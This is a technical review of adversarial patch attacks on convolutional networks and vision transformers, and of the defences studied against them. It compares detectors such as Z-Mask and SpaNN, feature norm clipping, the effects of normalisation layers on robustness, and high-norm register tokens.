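Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on three segmentation networks with Cityscapes images and three object detectors with COCO photographs. They compared it with Local Gradient Smoothing, which dampens abrupt pixel changes, and MaskNet, a separate network trained to predict which pixels to cover. The table gives the results for the largest patches, 600 by 300 pixels on Cityscapes and 200 by 200 on COCO. The detector scores are mAP, and the segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. Both are out of 100, and the mIoU excludes the pixels under the patch.

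| Network | Clean image | Random patch | Adversarial patch | With smoothing | With MaskNet | With Z-Mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDRNet (mIoU) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| BiSeNet (mIoU) | 68.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 53.5 | 62.1 |
| ICNet (mIoU) | 78.5 | 74.6 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 35.7 | 30.8 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| SSD (mAP) | 26.4 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 20.5 |
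| RetinaNet (mAP) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 21.2 | 30.5 |

The first three columns of scores are for networks without a defence. A random patch is a useful comparison because it hides part of the image but is not designed to mislead the network, so a defence that covers the adversarial patch can be expected to do about as well. Z-Mask came within about a point of that level on four of the six networks. On DDRNet it fell seven points short, and MaskNet did almost as well as Z-Mask. On clean images, Z-Mask lowered scores by at most 1.1 points, whereas MaskNet lowered RetinaNet's by 9.0. Smoothing did better than Z-Mask against the smallest patches on Faster R-CNN, but those patches did little harm even without a defence.

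Z-Mask, HyperNeuron and FPDA all perfectly separated images with adversarial patches from clean ones. This supports the view that ordinary patch attacks produce strong activations in other convolutional networks as well as in image classifiers. Rossolini and colleagues had to design patches that produce weaker activations to find differences between the three detectors.

The results for random patches suggest that large activations are not specific to attacks. Z-Mask left DDRNet's score on clean images unchanged at 77.8 but lowered its score on images with a random patch from 76.1 to 73.1. It also left ICNet's clean score unchanged but raised its score with a random patch from 74.6 to 76.8. Z-Mask must have covered parts of many of the images with random patches, probably the patches themselves, although they were not optimised to cause errors. The perfect detection scores come from comparing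 images that have adversarial patches with images that have none, which is easier than telling an adversarial patch from a harmless one.

### Printed patches and simulated streets

Printing and photographing a patch weakens its effect on the network, including the activations used to detect the patch. Rossolini and colleagues tested whether enough of this signal remains in APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs containing printed patches designed to cause false detections in Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet or SSD. They compared these photographs with 1,000 ordinary COCO images, using the settings they had chosen for digital patches.

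The reported measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| HyperNeuron | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| FPDA | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| Z-Mask | 0.986 | 0.987 |

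All three detectors did well, and the simple sums were nearly as good as Z-Mask. But the patched and clean photographs came from different collections, so differences in scenery, lighting or cameras could also have changed the scores. A fairer comparison would use the same scene with and without the patch. Rossolini and colleagues left out SSD because it shrinks its input so much that the printed patches cover only a few pixels and no longer work.

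Rossolini tested FPDA on the same scenes with and without the patch's pattern, using five frames of a printed patch and the segmentation network ICNet. FPDA flagged two frames and missed three, in which the patch changed the class of fewer than 15% of the pixels outside it. When he covered the patch with white pixels, the scores of the two flagged frames fell below the threshold. These results link the high scores to the printed pattern and suggest that scores rise with the patch's effect on the segmentation, but five frames are too few to estimate a detection rate.

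Rossolini made the same comparison on a larger scale in the CARLA driving simulator. He placed patches on billboards in nine scenes and on a truck in a tenth, and compared each set of images with the same images without the patch. The table gives the average AUC over the ten scenes, calculated from his results, and Z-Mask's lowest AUC in any scene.

| Network | Task | HyperNeuron | FPDA | Z-Mask | Z-Mask, worst scene |
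|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDRNet | Segmentation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| BiSeNet | Segmentation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| RetinaNet | Object detection | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Stereo R-CNN | 3D object detection | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| AdaBins | Depth estimation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| GLPDepth | Depth estimation | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

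These results are much less uniform than those on Cityscapes and APRICOT. Rossolini had refitted Z-Mask on simulator images with and without patches, so unfamiliar images cannot explain its failures. Several patches barely lowered DDRNet's segmentation score, so a weak signal there does not contradict the link between large activations and errors. The mAP of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet also changed little, but Rossolini points out that the patches had a real effect that mAP does not capture, and his example images show many false detections. Ineffective patches are therefore a less likely explanation for the weak signals in those two networks.

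The depth estimators provide the clearest counterexamples. In one billboard scene, a patch nearly doubled AdaBins's error, from 11.8 to 22.2, yet all three detectors had an AUC of about 0.3. An AUC below 0.5 means that patched images tended to score lower than their clean versions. Z-Mask still reduced the error to 16.4, so the patch must often have stood out from the rest of the image in its heatmaps. One possible reason for the low scores is that Z-Mask averages its score over the masked area, so a small, very active natural object in a clean image can outscore a large patch.

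Z-Mask also failed to find the patch in GLPDepth. The patch in the same scene raised the error from 12.5 to 19.6, and masking did not reduce it. GLPDepth has a transformer encoder, and every detector examined only the layer that first turns image squares into tokens, so they would have missed a strong effect in later layers. Still, the result shows that a patch can do considerable harm without producing unusually strong activations in the layer a detector examines.

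### Comparing many thresholds

The layer also matters in segmentation networks. Rossolini reports that summing all channels of an early layer and applying a threshold did not reveal patches in these networks. A small set of channels in BiSeNet's first layers responded strongly to the patch, but the sum obscured their response. Giving more weight to the channels that were more active inside the patch than outside made the patch stand out clearly. Choosing these weights requires knowing where the patch is, so Rossolini used Z-Mask to locate it in the first frame of a video and then tracked it with the channel weights.

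SpaNN, a detector by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, also uses an early layer. It sums the activations at each position of the first convolutional layer and compares each sum with 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the largest sum in steps of five percentage points. Each threshold gives a map of ones and zeros.

A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring active positions in each map. SpaNN records the number of active positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster and how much this distance varies between clusters. Each quantity forms a curve with 20 points, which SpaNN rescales to lie between −1 and 1. A small neural network then uses the curves' shapes to classify whether the image contains a patch. Because the thresholds are relative, SpaNN's success is evidence that patches rearrange activation, but not that they produce large feature norms.

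Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on images with one patch, then tested it on images with one, two or four. The table gives its accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, counting only attacks that changed the prediction. The patches were 32 by 32 pixels, and half the test images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
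| 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

Themis uses the same layer as SpaNN but a single activation threshold. It looks for windows with many active positions, covers one window at a time and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. It performed slightly better than SpaNN against one patch but far worse against more than one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute such failures partly to fixed thresholds, because the best value depends on the network and the data, and an attacker can design a patch whose activations stay below the threshold. In this test, the search for a single patch is at least as likely a cause, because when Themis covers one of two patches, the other can keep the prediction wrong and prevent an alarm.

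The same study suggests that using many thresholds helps moderately. With four thresholds instead of 20, SpaNN's accuracy on all single-patch attacks fell from 96.6% to 93.4% on ImageNet and from 95.7% to 88.0% on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs for object detection. With 50 thresholds instead of 20, accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet but fell to 92.7% on Pascal VOC, possibly because SpaNN had learned details of the limited training data.

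SpaNN was less accurate when the attack was a natural-looking patch that it had not seen in training. For successful single-patch attacks on the object detector YOLOv2, it was right for 86.1% of Pascal VOC images, compared with 80.5% for Themis. On INRIA, a collection of pictures of people, SpaNN was right for 90.2% and Themis for 87.9%. But this patch succeeded on only 66 of the 288 INRIA images, so the difference is three images out of 132.

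### False alarms and reference data

An ordinary object can have many of the properties that these detectors look for. A brightly coloured sign with sharp edges strongly activates early filters, and its activations form a connected area much like a patch's. According to Rossolini and colleagues, deeper layers should help to distinguish the sign from a patch, but Yu and colleagues' norm maps show that ordinary photographs can produce long feature vectors there too.

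Even a low rate of false alarms can make a detector impractical. For his test with a printed patch, Rossolini chose a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images. At 30 frames per second, this would produce 18 false alarms a minute on average, probably in clusters because consecutive frames are similar. With Z-Mask, a false alarm can also hide a real object. In one simulated scene without a patch, masking reduced BiSeNet's mIoU from 23.7 to 18.9.

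All of these detectors need a reference for normal activations. FPDA and Z-Mask take their means and standard deviations from clean images, so a change of camera, weather or location could make ordinary activations appear unusual. Both also need patched images to set their thresholds. SpaNN doesn't use fixed activation levels, but it has to be retrained for each dataset, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider its main limitation.

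They also trained a version of SpaNN without patched images, using random numbers in place of the curves from attacks. Its accuracy against single patches on ImageNet was 93.8%, compared with 96.6% for the standard version. On Pascal VOC with the natural-looking patch, its accuracy fell to 71.7%, compared with about 85% for the standard version. Training on clean images alone can therefore be enough to detect some patches, but training on attacks can make a detector much more accurate against inconspicuous ones.

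### Detection and the cause of the error

A detector needs only a sign that usually accompanies a patch, even if that sign is unrelated to the error. A high-contrast square will strongly activate the first layer of almost any convolutional network, including networks it does not fool. In the single-patch trials on ImageNet, SpaNN was right for 96.7% of images when the attacks succeeded and 96.4% when they failed. If the pattern SpaNN detects were enough to cause the error, the failed attacks should have been much harder to detect.

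Some methods do not need activations. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy (unusually irregular detail) in the pixels, and was 89.1% accurate with one patch. Many patches are therefore visibly different from ordinary image content, which may partly explain strong early activations. Activations in deeper layers are more closely connected to the output. In the few frames with printed patches, FPDA's scores rose with the damage, and Rossolini and colleagues found that patches trained to keep activations low did less harm.

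Z-Mask's recovery of correct predictions also does not show whether the size of the activations matters, because covering the patch removes the large activations together with the patch's other effects, including any change in the direction of the feature vectors. The recovery shows that the patch caused the error, which the comparison with clean images had already shown. To test the effect of size, researchers have to reduce the activations inside the network while leaving the patch in the image.

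## Clipping and normalising features in convolutional networks

Feature norm clipping (FNC) leaves the patch in the image and shortens the long feature vectors inside the network. Yu and colleagues designed it as a defence, but it also tests whether a patch succeeds because its feature vectors are long. If so, shortening them without changing their direction should restore many of the correct predictions.

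For a feature map with $h$ by $w$ positions, FNC replaces each feature vector $f_{i,j}$ with

$$g_{i,j}=\frac{f_{i,j}}{\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert,\;\alpha m\big),\qquad m=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert$$

The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the original, and the minimum sets its new length. FNC shortens any vector longer than $\alpha m$ to that length, where $m$ is the map's mean norm, and leaves the others unchanged. Because the limit depends on the image's own mean, FNC needs no record of normal activations, unlike Z-Mask and FPDA.

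Yu and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.1, which is low enough to affect ordinary photographs too. At 1.0, FNC shortens every vector of above-average length to the average. Weak features can still be distinguished from average ones by their length, but strong features no longer can.

### A clipping example with 49 vectors

Suppose a final 7 by 7 feature map has 48 vectors of length 1 and one of length 20 at the patch. The mean norm is 68/49, or 1.39, so with $\alpha = 1.1$ the limit is 1.53. FNC shortens the patch's vector from 20 to 1.53 and leaves the other 48 unchanged. The patch's share of the total length falls from 29% to 3%.

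If nine of the 49 vectors have length 20, they raise the mean to 4.49 and the limit to 4.94, so each is still almost five times as long as an ordinary vector after clipping. Their combined share falls only from 82% to 53%. In the third row of the table, a single vector of extreme length raises the limit instead. The last column shows the result of applying the formula again to the clipped map.

| Long vectors among the 49 | Limit | Share before | Share after | Share after a second clip |
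|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One of length 20 | 1.53 | 29% | 3% | 2% |
| Nine of length 20 | 4.94 | 82% | 53% | 30% |
| One of length 1,000 | 23.5 | 95% | 33% | 3% |

A single FNC layer therefore puts no fixed cap on the patch's share, because the patch's own vectors help set the clipping limit. A second clip works against the one extreme vector but helps much less against nine long ones. Further clips cannot push the share of those nine below 18%, their share if all 49 vectors were equally long, so the size of the area the patch affects matters more than the strength of the effect.

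A real patch on ResNet-50 covers about two and a half cells of the final feature map, so it falls somewhere between the cases of one long vector and nine.

### Where the layers go

Yu and colleagues insert an FNC layer after every main building block of a network, which in ResNet-50 means after each of the 16 residual blocks. Each block passes its clipped output to the next, and this repeated clipping limits the build-up of the incremental feature norm ratio from stage to stage. The ratio was lower with FNC at each depth they examined, and the difference from the unprotected network grew towards the output.

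FNC has no weights to train and can be added to an already trained network. However, it disturbs the batch normalisation layers, because their stored means and standard deviations describe the unclipped activations. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and clipping earlier in the network reduces its activations by a fifth. The new mean is 1.6, so subtracting the stored mean shifts the mean normalised value from 0 to −0.4. A ReLU then sets more of the channel to zero than it should. To correct this, Yu and colleagues run the training images through the clipped network again and update the stored statistics, which takes little time compared with training. FNC adds about 5% to the arithmetic operations in ResNet-50.

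### The effect on gradients

Clipping also changes how the network responds to small changes in a vector. For a clipped vector, the matrix of derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial g_{i,j}}{\partial f_{i,j}}=\frac{\alpha m}{\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert}\,(I-P_{i,j})+\varepsilon_{i,j},\qquad P_{i,j}=\frac{f_{i,j}f_{i,j}^{\top}}{\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert^2}$$

$P$ extracts the part of a change that lies along the vector, and $I-P$ keeps the perpendicular part, which clipping shrinks by the same factor as the vector itself. In the example with one vector of length 20, this factor is 1.53/20, or about 0.08. The term $\varepsilon$ appears because a longer vector slightly raises the mean and therefore the limit. It is at most $\alpha/hw$, or about 0.02 on a map of 49 positions, so lengthening the patch's vector by 1 lengthens the clipped vector by at most about 0.02.

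Yu and colleagues plotted the gradients for images with a patch in the centre. In the network with FNC, the effective receptive field was much weaker at the patch than in the area around it, so pixels under the patch had less influence on the features than nearby pixels.

Clipping limits only a feature vector's length. The vector keeps its direction, so an attacker can turn it as easily as before, although the turned vector has less influence. The weak gradient also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. An attack may fail because no effective patch exists, or because small gradients slow the search for one, as saturated attention weights do in a transformer.

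### Results against patches optimised for the defence

Yu and colleagues tested FNC with adaptive attacks, optimising each patch through the clipping layers. Each patch covered 5% of the image and aimed to make the network classify the image as "toaster". The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy against LaVAN patches on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Defence | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50 attacked | Inception-V3 clean | Inception-V3 attacked | MobileNet-V2 clean | MobileNet-V2 attacked |
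|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.1 | 0.3 | 77.9 | 0.3 | 71.6 | 4.8 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 69.8 | 0.6 | 75.0 | 1.7 | 65.3 | 11.5 |
| Digital Watermarking | 42.4 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 30.2 | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| PatchGuard | 67.0 | 31.6 | 74.8 | 23.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| FNC, α = 1.0 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 52.0 |
| FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 74.3 | 59.0 | 65.5 | 48.9 |

On ResNet-50, FNC raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 59.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.3%. FNC's results on all three networks differed by no more than a percentage point when the patch was Brown and colleagues' original type. MobileNet-V2 benefited least and lost the most clean accuracy, about six percentage points with the looser setting.

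Digital Watermarking has low clean accuracy because it erases the region with the greatest influence on the prediction, which in a clean photograph is usually the object itself. This erasing step has no usable derivative, so Yu and colleagues had to approximate its gradient, and their attack on this defence may have been weaker than the others. PatchGuard, which masks suspicious local features, is meant for networks with small receptive fields. Here it ran on networks with large ones, so its scores are weak evidence of how it performs in the networks it was designed for.

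On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Yu and colleagues used ResNet-110 and the target class "dog". They also included Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), a form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that contain simulated attacks. DOA required too much computation to run on ImageNet.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Attacked with LaVAN (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
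| None | 94.1 | 27.2 |
| Digital Watermarking | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 91.7 | 35.0 |
| DOA | 93.4 | 44.8 |
| PatchGuard | 92.5 | 54.9 |
| FNC, α = 1.2 | 92.7 | 54.9 |
| FNC and DOA | 91.9 | 67.3 |

FNC and PatchGuard tied on this dataset, although FNC had a large lead on ImageNet. Adding DOA raised FNC's robust accuracy by 12.4 points, from 54.9% to 67.3%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The two may work well together because adversarial training can make the vectors less misleading, and FNC limits the weight of any that still mislead.

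These results are good evidence that the length of the feature vectors matters. The same kind of attack that defeated ResNet-50 almost every time failed on more than half of all images once the network limited feature norms. The results do not isolate the effect of length perfectly, because a convolution mixes neighbouring vectors, and shortening one of them changes the direction of the mixture in the next layer. A cleaner test would be to take a patch made for the unprotected network and clip only the final feature map, just before pooling.

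ResNet-50 with FNC was almost 14 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, even though none of its feature vectors could be very long. The model may have misclassified some of those images because the patch covered the object, and a test with a plain square would show how many. In the rest, the patch must have changed the direction of feature vectors or changed many vectors at once. The defence's inventors measured all of these robust accuracies with their own attacks, so independent retests are a better guide to its robustness.

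### How the settings and the patch change the result

Yu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and the number of FNC layers separately. Loosening the limit or removing layers raised clean accuracy, because the network then altered ordinary features less, but robust accuracy dropped when the limit became too loose or the layers too few. They always kept the layer after the last residual block, which clips the map that goes into the pooling step. Limiting norms only at that point is therefore not enough for full protection. By that depth, the patch already influences many positions, as in the example with nine long vectors.

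The next table shows how FNC on ResNet-50 coped with other patches of the same area. All figures are for $\alpha$ = 1.0.

| LaVAN patch | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Square, target "toaster" | 58.3 |
| Square, target "black swan" | 57.5 |
| Square, target "water jug" | 63.3 |
| Square, target "paper towel" | 55.7 |
| Twice as wide as high, target "toaster" | 58.1 |
| Four times as wide as high, target "toaster" | 55.4 |
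| Fitted to a single image | 50.6 |

The choice of target class changed robust accuracy by up to 7.6 points. An attacker who only wants to cause an error would choose the most effective class, so robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most 55.7%. It is probably lower, because Yu and colleagues tried only four of the thousand classes. Stretching the patch helped the attacker less, probably because the wide receptive field already blurs a square patch.

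Single-image patches reduced robust accuracy by 7.7 points, but half of the images were still classified correctly. This suggests that long feature vectors help these patches as well.

Yu and colleagues also show a picture on which FNC failed, whose correct label is "chocolate sauce". They suggest that the sauce has too little texture to produce long feature vectors. FNC shortens long vectors but doesn't lengthen short ones, so the patch's vectors can still outweigh the object's after clipping. If this explanation is right, FNC should be least reliable for smooth, plain or blurred objects. One example can't establish that, but measuring accuracy for each class would be a straightforward test.

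### Feature norm suppressing

Clipping multiplies each vector by a factor that stays at 1 up to the length limit and then falls in inverse proportion to the vector's length, so every vector over the limit is shortened to the limit. Feature norm suppressing (FNS), the method in the 2025 follow-up by Yu and colleagues, generalises this to other non-increasing functions of length. If the factor falls more steeply, the longest vectors end up shorter than those just above the limit.

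Instead of clipping vectors to the limit $\alpha m$, a function could shrink those above it to a new length of $(\alpha m)^2$ divided by the old length. With nine vectors of length 20 among 49, the limit is 4.94 and each long vector shrinks to 1.22. Their combined share of the total length falls from 82% to about 22%, compared with 53% under plain clipping. However, the function also shrinks strong features of real objects. An attacker who knows the function can also aim for vectors exactly at the limit, which both methods leave unchanged.

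The code that jschenthu published for the method includes three versions, FNS-C, FNS-E and FNS-G. FNS-C is plain clipping. FNS-E uses the same program but raises a second setting from 1.0 to 1.5, and FNS-G uses a separate Gaussian function. On ImageNet, the limits are 1.1 times the mean norm for FNS-C, 1.15 for FNS-E and 1.13 for FNS-G. On CIFAR-10, where the patch covers 10% of the image, they are 1.2 for FNS-C and 1.25 for the other two. The slightly looser limits for FNS-E and FNS-G fit the expectation that a steeper function would otherwise damage ordinary features. The code does not list the accuracies these settings produced, so it does not show whether FNS-E or FNS-G is more robust than clipping.

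For object detectors, the follow-up replaces the ordinary feature norm with a channel-aware norm. The ordinary norm treats all channels alike, so it poorly predicts what a patch can do in a detector. To make an object disappear, the attacker has to lower particular scores, and an activation affects those scores far more in a channel with a large weight for them than in other channels. A feature vector with a typical norm could therefore hide an object if its activity is in the heavily weighted channels. Labarbarie and colleagues' measurements make this plausible, because their patch changed largely the same small group of channels in every photograph.

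In the code's detection experiments, the clipping limits are 1.35 for FNS-C and 1.4 for the other two versions. These are looser than the limits for either set of classifiers, possibly because a detector needs the difference between average and strong features to locate objects, so tight clipping would harm detection more than classification.

### Batch normalisation and faint perturbations

Most convolutional networks already normalise their activations, but it is unclear whether this offers any of the same protection against patches. The evidence so far comes from attacks that change every pixel of the image slightly, and batch normalisation usually makes a network less robust to those.

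In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error, keeping the total change within a small limit. On photographs of house numbers, batch normalisation raised a small network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 27.1% to about 10%.

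The same pattern appeared in four VGG networks for ImageNet, each publicly available with and without batch normalisation. Under attack, the normalised versions had top-5 accuracy 8.5 to 11 percentage points lower than the plain versions, and top-1 accuracy 2.4 to 4.2 points lower. The results for random noise were less consistent. Noise harmed the normalised networks more on small images, but on ImageNet the normalised VGG-16 was more robust to noise than the plain version. Galloway and colleagues used only 20 PGD steps and write that they did not intend a formal security evaluation.

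Their explanation is that normalisation removes differences in activation mean and variance between inputs, which a network needs to separate a clear example from an ambiguous one. If so, strong activations carry useful information about confidence, and any method that evens out feature norms discards some of it. FNC's loss of clean accuracy fits this argument.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) compared batch, instance, group and layer normalisation in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. Instance normalisation rescales each channel of an image separately. Group normalisation rescales each group of channels separately, and in this comparison layer normalisation rescales all channels and positions of an image together. The table shows results for ResNet-50 under a PGD attack.

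| Normalisation | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet attacked (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 attacked (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.60 | 28.00 | 92.15 | 29.24 |
| Batch | 76.54 | 19.50 | 95.60 | 9.15 |
| Instance | 67.97 | 13.65 | 93.40 | 10.80 |
| Layer | 71.08 | 17.38 | 90.37 | 7.24 |
| Group | 74.69 | 20.34 | 92.61 | 6.43 |

The networks without normalisation were the most robust on both datasets, even where normalisation also lowered clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues believe that normalisation makes it easier to learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the right class on ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse. In support, they found that input gradients differed more between an image and a slightly noisy copy in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation had little effect on this difference in adversarially trained networks.

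*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) offers the rival explanation that batch normalisation records its means and standard deviations on clean training images, whereas attacked images have different ones. Recalculating these statistics from the batch of attacked images raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 4.4% to 19.0%. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-20's from 23.1% to 46.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%.

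Outdated statistics cannot fully explain the loss of robustness, because instance, layer and group normalisation also made Benz and colleagues' networks less robust, even though these methods calculate their statistics from the current image. Updating the statistics is also hard for a system that classifies one image at a time, because it has no batch from which to calculate reliable ones. Awais and colleagues therefore propose replacing batch normalisation with RobustNorm, which they report gives better accuracy under attack on several datasets.

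Batch normalisation does less harm in networks trained to resist attacks, and its layers can even help. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and retrained only its batch normalisation layers on attacked images. This made the network moderately robust, which training only these layers from scratch on top of random features did not achieve. The layers can also be removed. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without normalisation layers reached 74.06% clean accuracy on ImageNet, only 2 points less than standard training.

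Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that, in some networks with batch normalisation, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change grows exponentially with depth. This can happen even when the weights never stretch their input. The proof compares an input made of a few independent patterns with a nearly identical one that also contains a trace of a new pattern. Each normalisation step can enlarge the trace, until the two outputs are far apart after many layers. In their simulations, pairs built this way separated exponentially, while random pairs of similar inputs did not.

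They also added noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested a trained ResNet-56 with batch normalisation. Noise that introduced new patterns did much more harm than noise of equal energy that only strengthened or weakened patterns already in the image. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment had no matching network without normalisation, so it can't show that normalisation caused the difference. The theorem also assumes normalisation based on the current input, whereas a deployed classifier with batch normalisation divides by constants.

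Clipping can also limit those constants. A batch normalisation layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the largest factor by which it multiplies any channel. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes reducing the learned scales so that this maximum stays below a limit. This is meant to keep the layers' benefits for training, because removing the layers made the networks more robust but noticeably less accurate. Unlike FNC, which limits the feature vectors of each image, this method limits the network once for all images.

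### Why these findings may not apply to patches

None of these normalisation studies used patches, and Fu and colleagues found with DeiT-S and ResNet-50 that a network's robustness to faint noise is a poor predictor of its robustness to a patch. The closest evidence is a single comparison on small images, in which Gu and colleagues found that a patch succeeded more often against a ResNet-18 after they added a second technique for rescaling the network.

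Standard normalisation probably does little against patches because batch normalisation, unlike FNC, does not bring an unusually large activation closer to its neighbours in the same channel.

Instance normalisation limits the patch's activation, but a large activation can still erase evidence from the rest of the image by shrinking the differences between other positions. In a channel with 49 positions, no value can be more than $\sqrt{48}$, or about 6.9, standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the patch produces an activation of 20 where the other 48 are close to 1. The standard deviation is then about 2.7, so a difference of 0.5 between two ordinary positions shrinks to 0.19. If the patch's activation is 2,000, its normalised value is still 6.9, but the same difference shrinks to 0.002.

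Layer normalisation applied separately at each position, as in vision transformers, would even out the lengths of the feature vectors. It would also make weak background vectors about as long as those of the main object, which FNC avoids. The version in Benz and colleagues' comparison rescales all of an image's features by one factor, so it leaves the ratios between positions largely intact and does not test per-position normalisation.

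Statistics shared across positions can carry information beyond the receptive field. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, trained a small one-dimensional network to output each position's location in a sequence of 600 random numbers. Each output's receptive field covered 64 positions to either side, so without normalisation the network succeeded only near the ends, where it could detect the edge. With instance normalisation, it learned to locate every position by passing signals through the shared mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation with stored statistics prevents this because those statistics don't depend on the current input.

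FNC similarly lets a patch affect vectors elsewhere in the map, because its limit depends on the mean norm of the whole map. In the example with one vector of length 20, the patch raises the limit from 1.10 to 1.53 at every position. FNC would shorten a background vector of length 1.4 to 1.10 in the clean image but leave it unchanged in the patched one, even though the patch's pixels may not reach that vector through any convolution. Yu and colleagues treat this effect as negligible, which is reasonable for a small change to one vector among 49, but the effect grows with the number of vectors the patch can lengthen.

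## Unusually large tokens in transformers and defences that alter them

Feature norm clipping (FNC), a defence that Yu and colleagues built for convolutional networks, shortens every long feature vector, whether or not a patch produced it. This lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about three points. Some vision transformers may lose more accuracy, because even on ordinary photographs they produce and rely on a few tokens with much larger norms than the rest.

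### Registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that a small number of tokens had exceptionally large norms in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on unlabelled images. These tokens were mostly in areas with little detail, such as a uniform background. The class token attended strongly to them, which left bright spots in the attention maps people use to see which parts of an image a model attends to. The large tokens held little information about their own image square but a lot about the whole image.

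Darcet and colleagues proposed that high-norm tokens arise because some squares nearly duplicate their neighbours, so a large transformer can overwrite their tokens without losing much and use them to collect information about the whole image. They therefore added registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image, and retrained the models. The high-norm tokens disappeared from the image squares, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

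### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of the network that produces the high norms. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They recorded the largest token norm after every attention step and every MLP, the small network that processes each token separately, across 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and immediately afterwards the class token's attention became concentrated on a few tokens.

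Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the token with the highest norm. Their activation maps also matched the positions of the other high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. For each one, they copied its highest activation to a token of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen token. The same change to random neurons had little effect, so the register neurons control where high-norm tokens appear.

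The model needs a high-norm token, but that token can be in any position, even outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token, initialized to zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations to it without retraining. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. When they instead set the register neurons to zero, accuracy fell by about 20%.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one token at a time from DINOv2's Large model to see what information each contained. Its ImageNet accuracy was 85.6% with the class token, 84.5% with a high-norm token and 73.3% with a token from the centre of the image. The added token also gave 84.5%, so the high-norm token's information had moved to it.

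### Why clipping works differently in a transformer

The dependence on long tokens is one obstacle to clipping, and layer normalisation is another. Layer normalisation rescales tokens to similar lengths before each block, so shortening a token without changing its direction has almost no effect on the queries, keys and values in the next attention layer. A patch token that dominated an attention head before clipping would still dominate it afterwards. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the next convolution or pooling step receives the shortened vector directly, so clipping immediately reduces the patch's contribution.

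Each block adds its output to the residual sum, so an update of a given length changes a longer token's direction less. If a token has length 100 and a block adds an update of length 10 at a right angle, the token turns by about 6 degrees. If clipping had first shortened the token to 20, the same update would turn it by about 27 degrees. A long token can therefore keep its content through many layers, but later blocks soon overwrite it if it is clipped.

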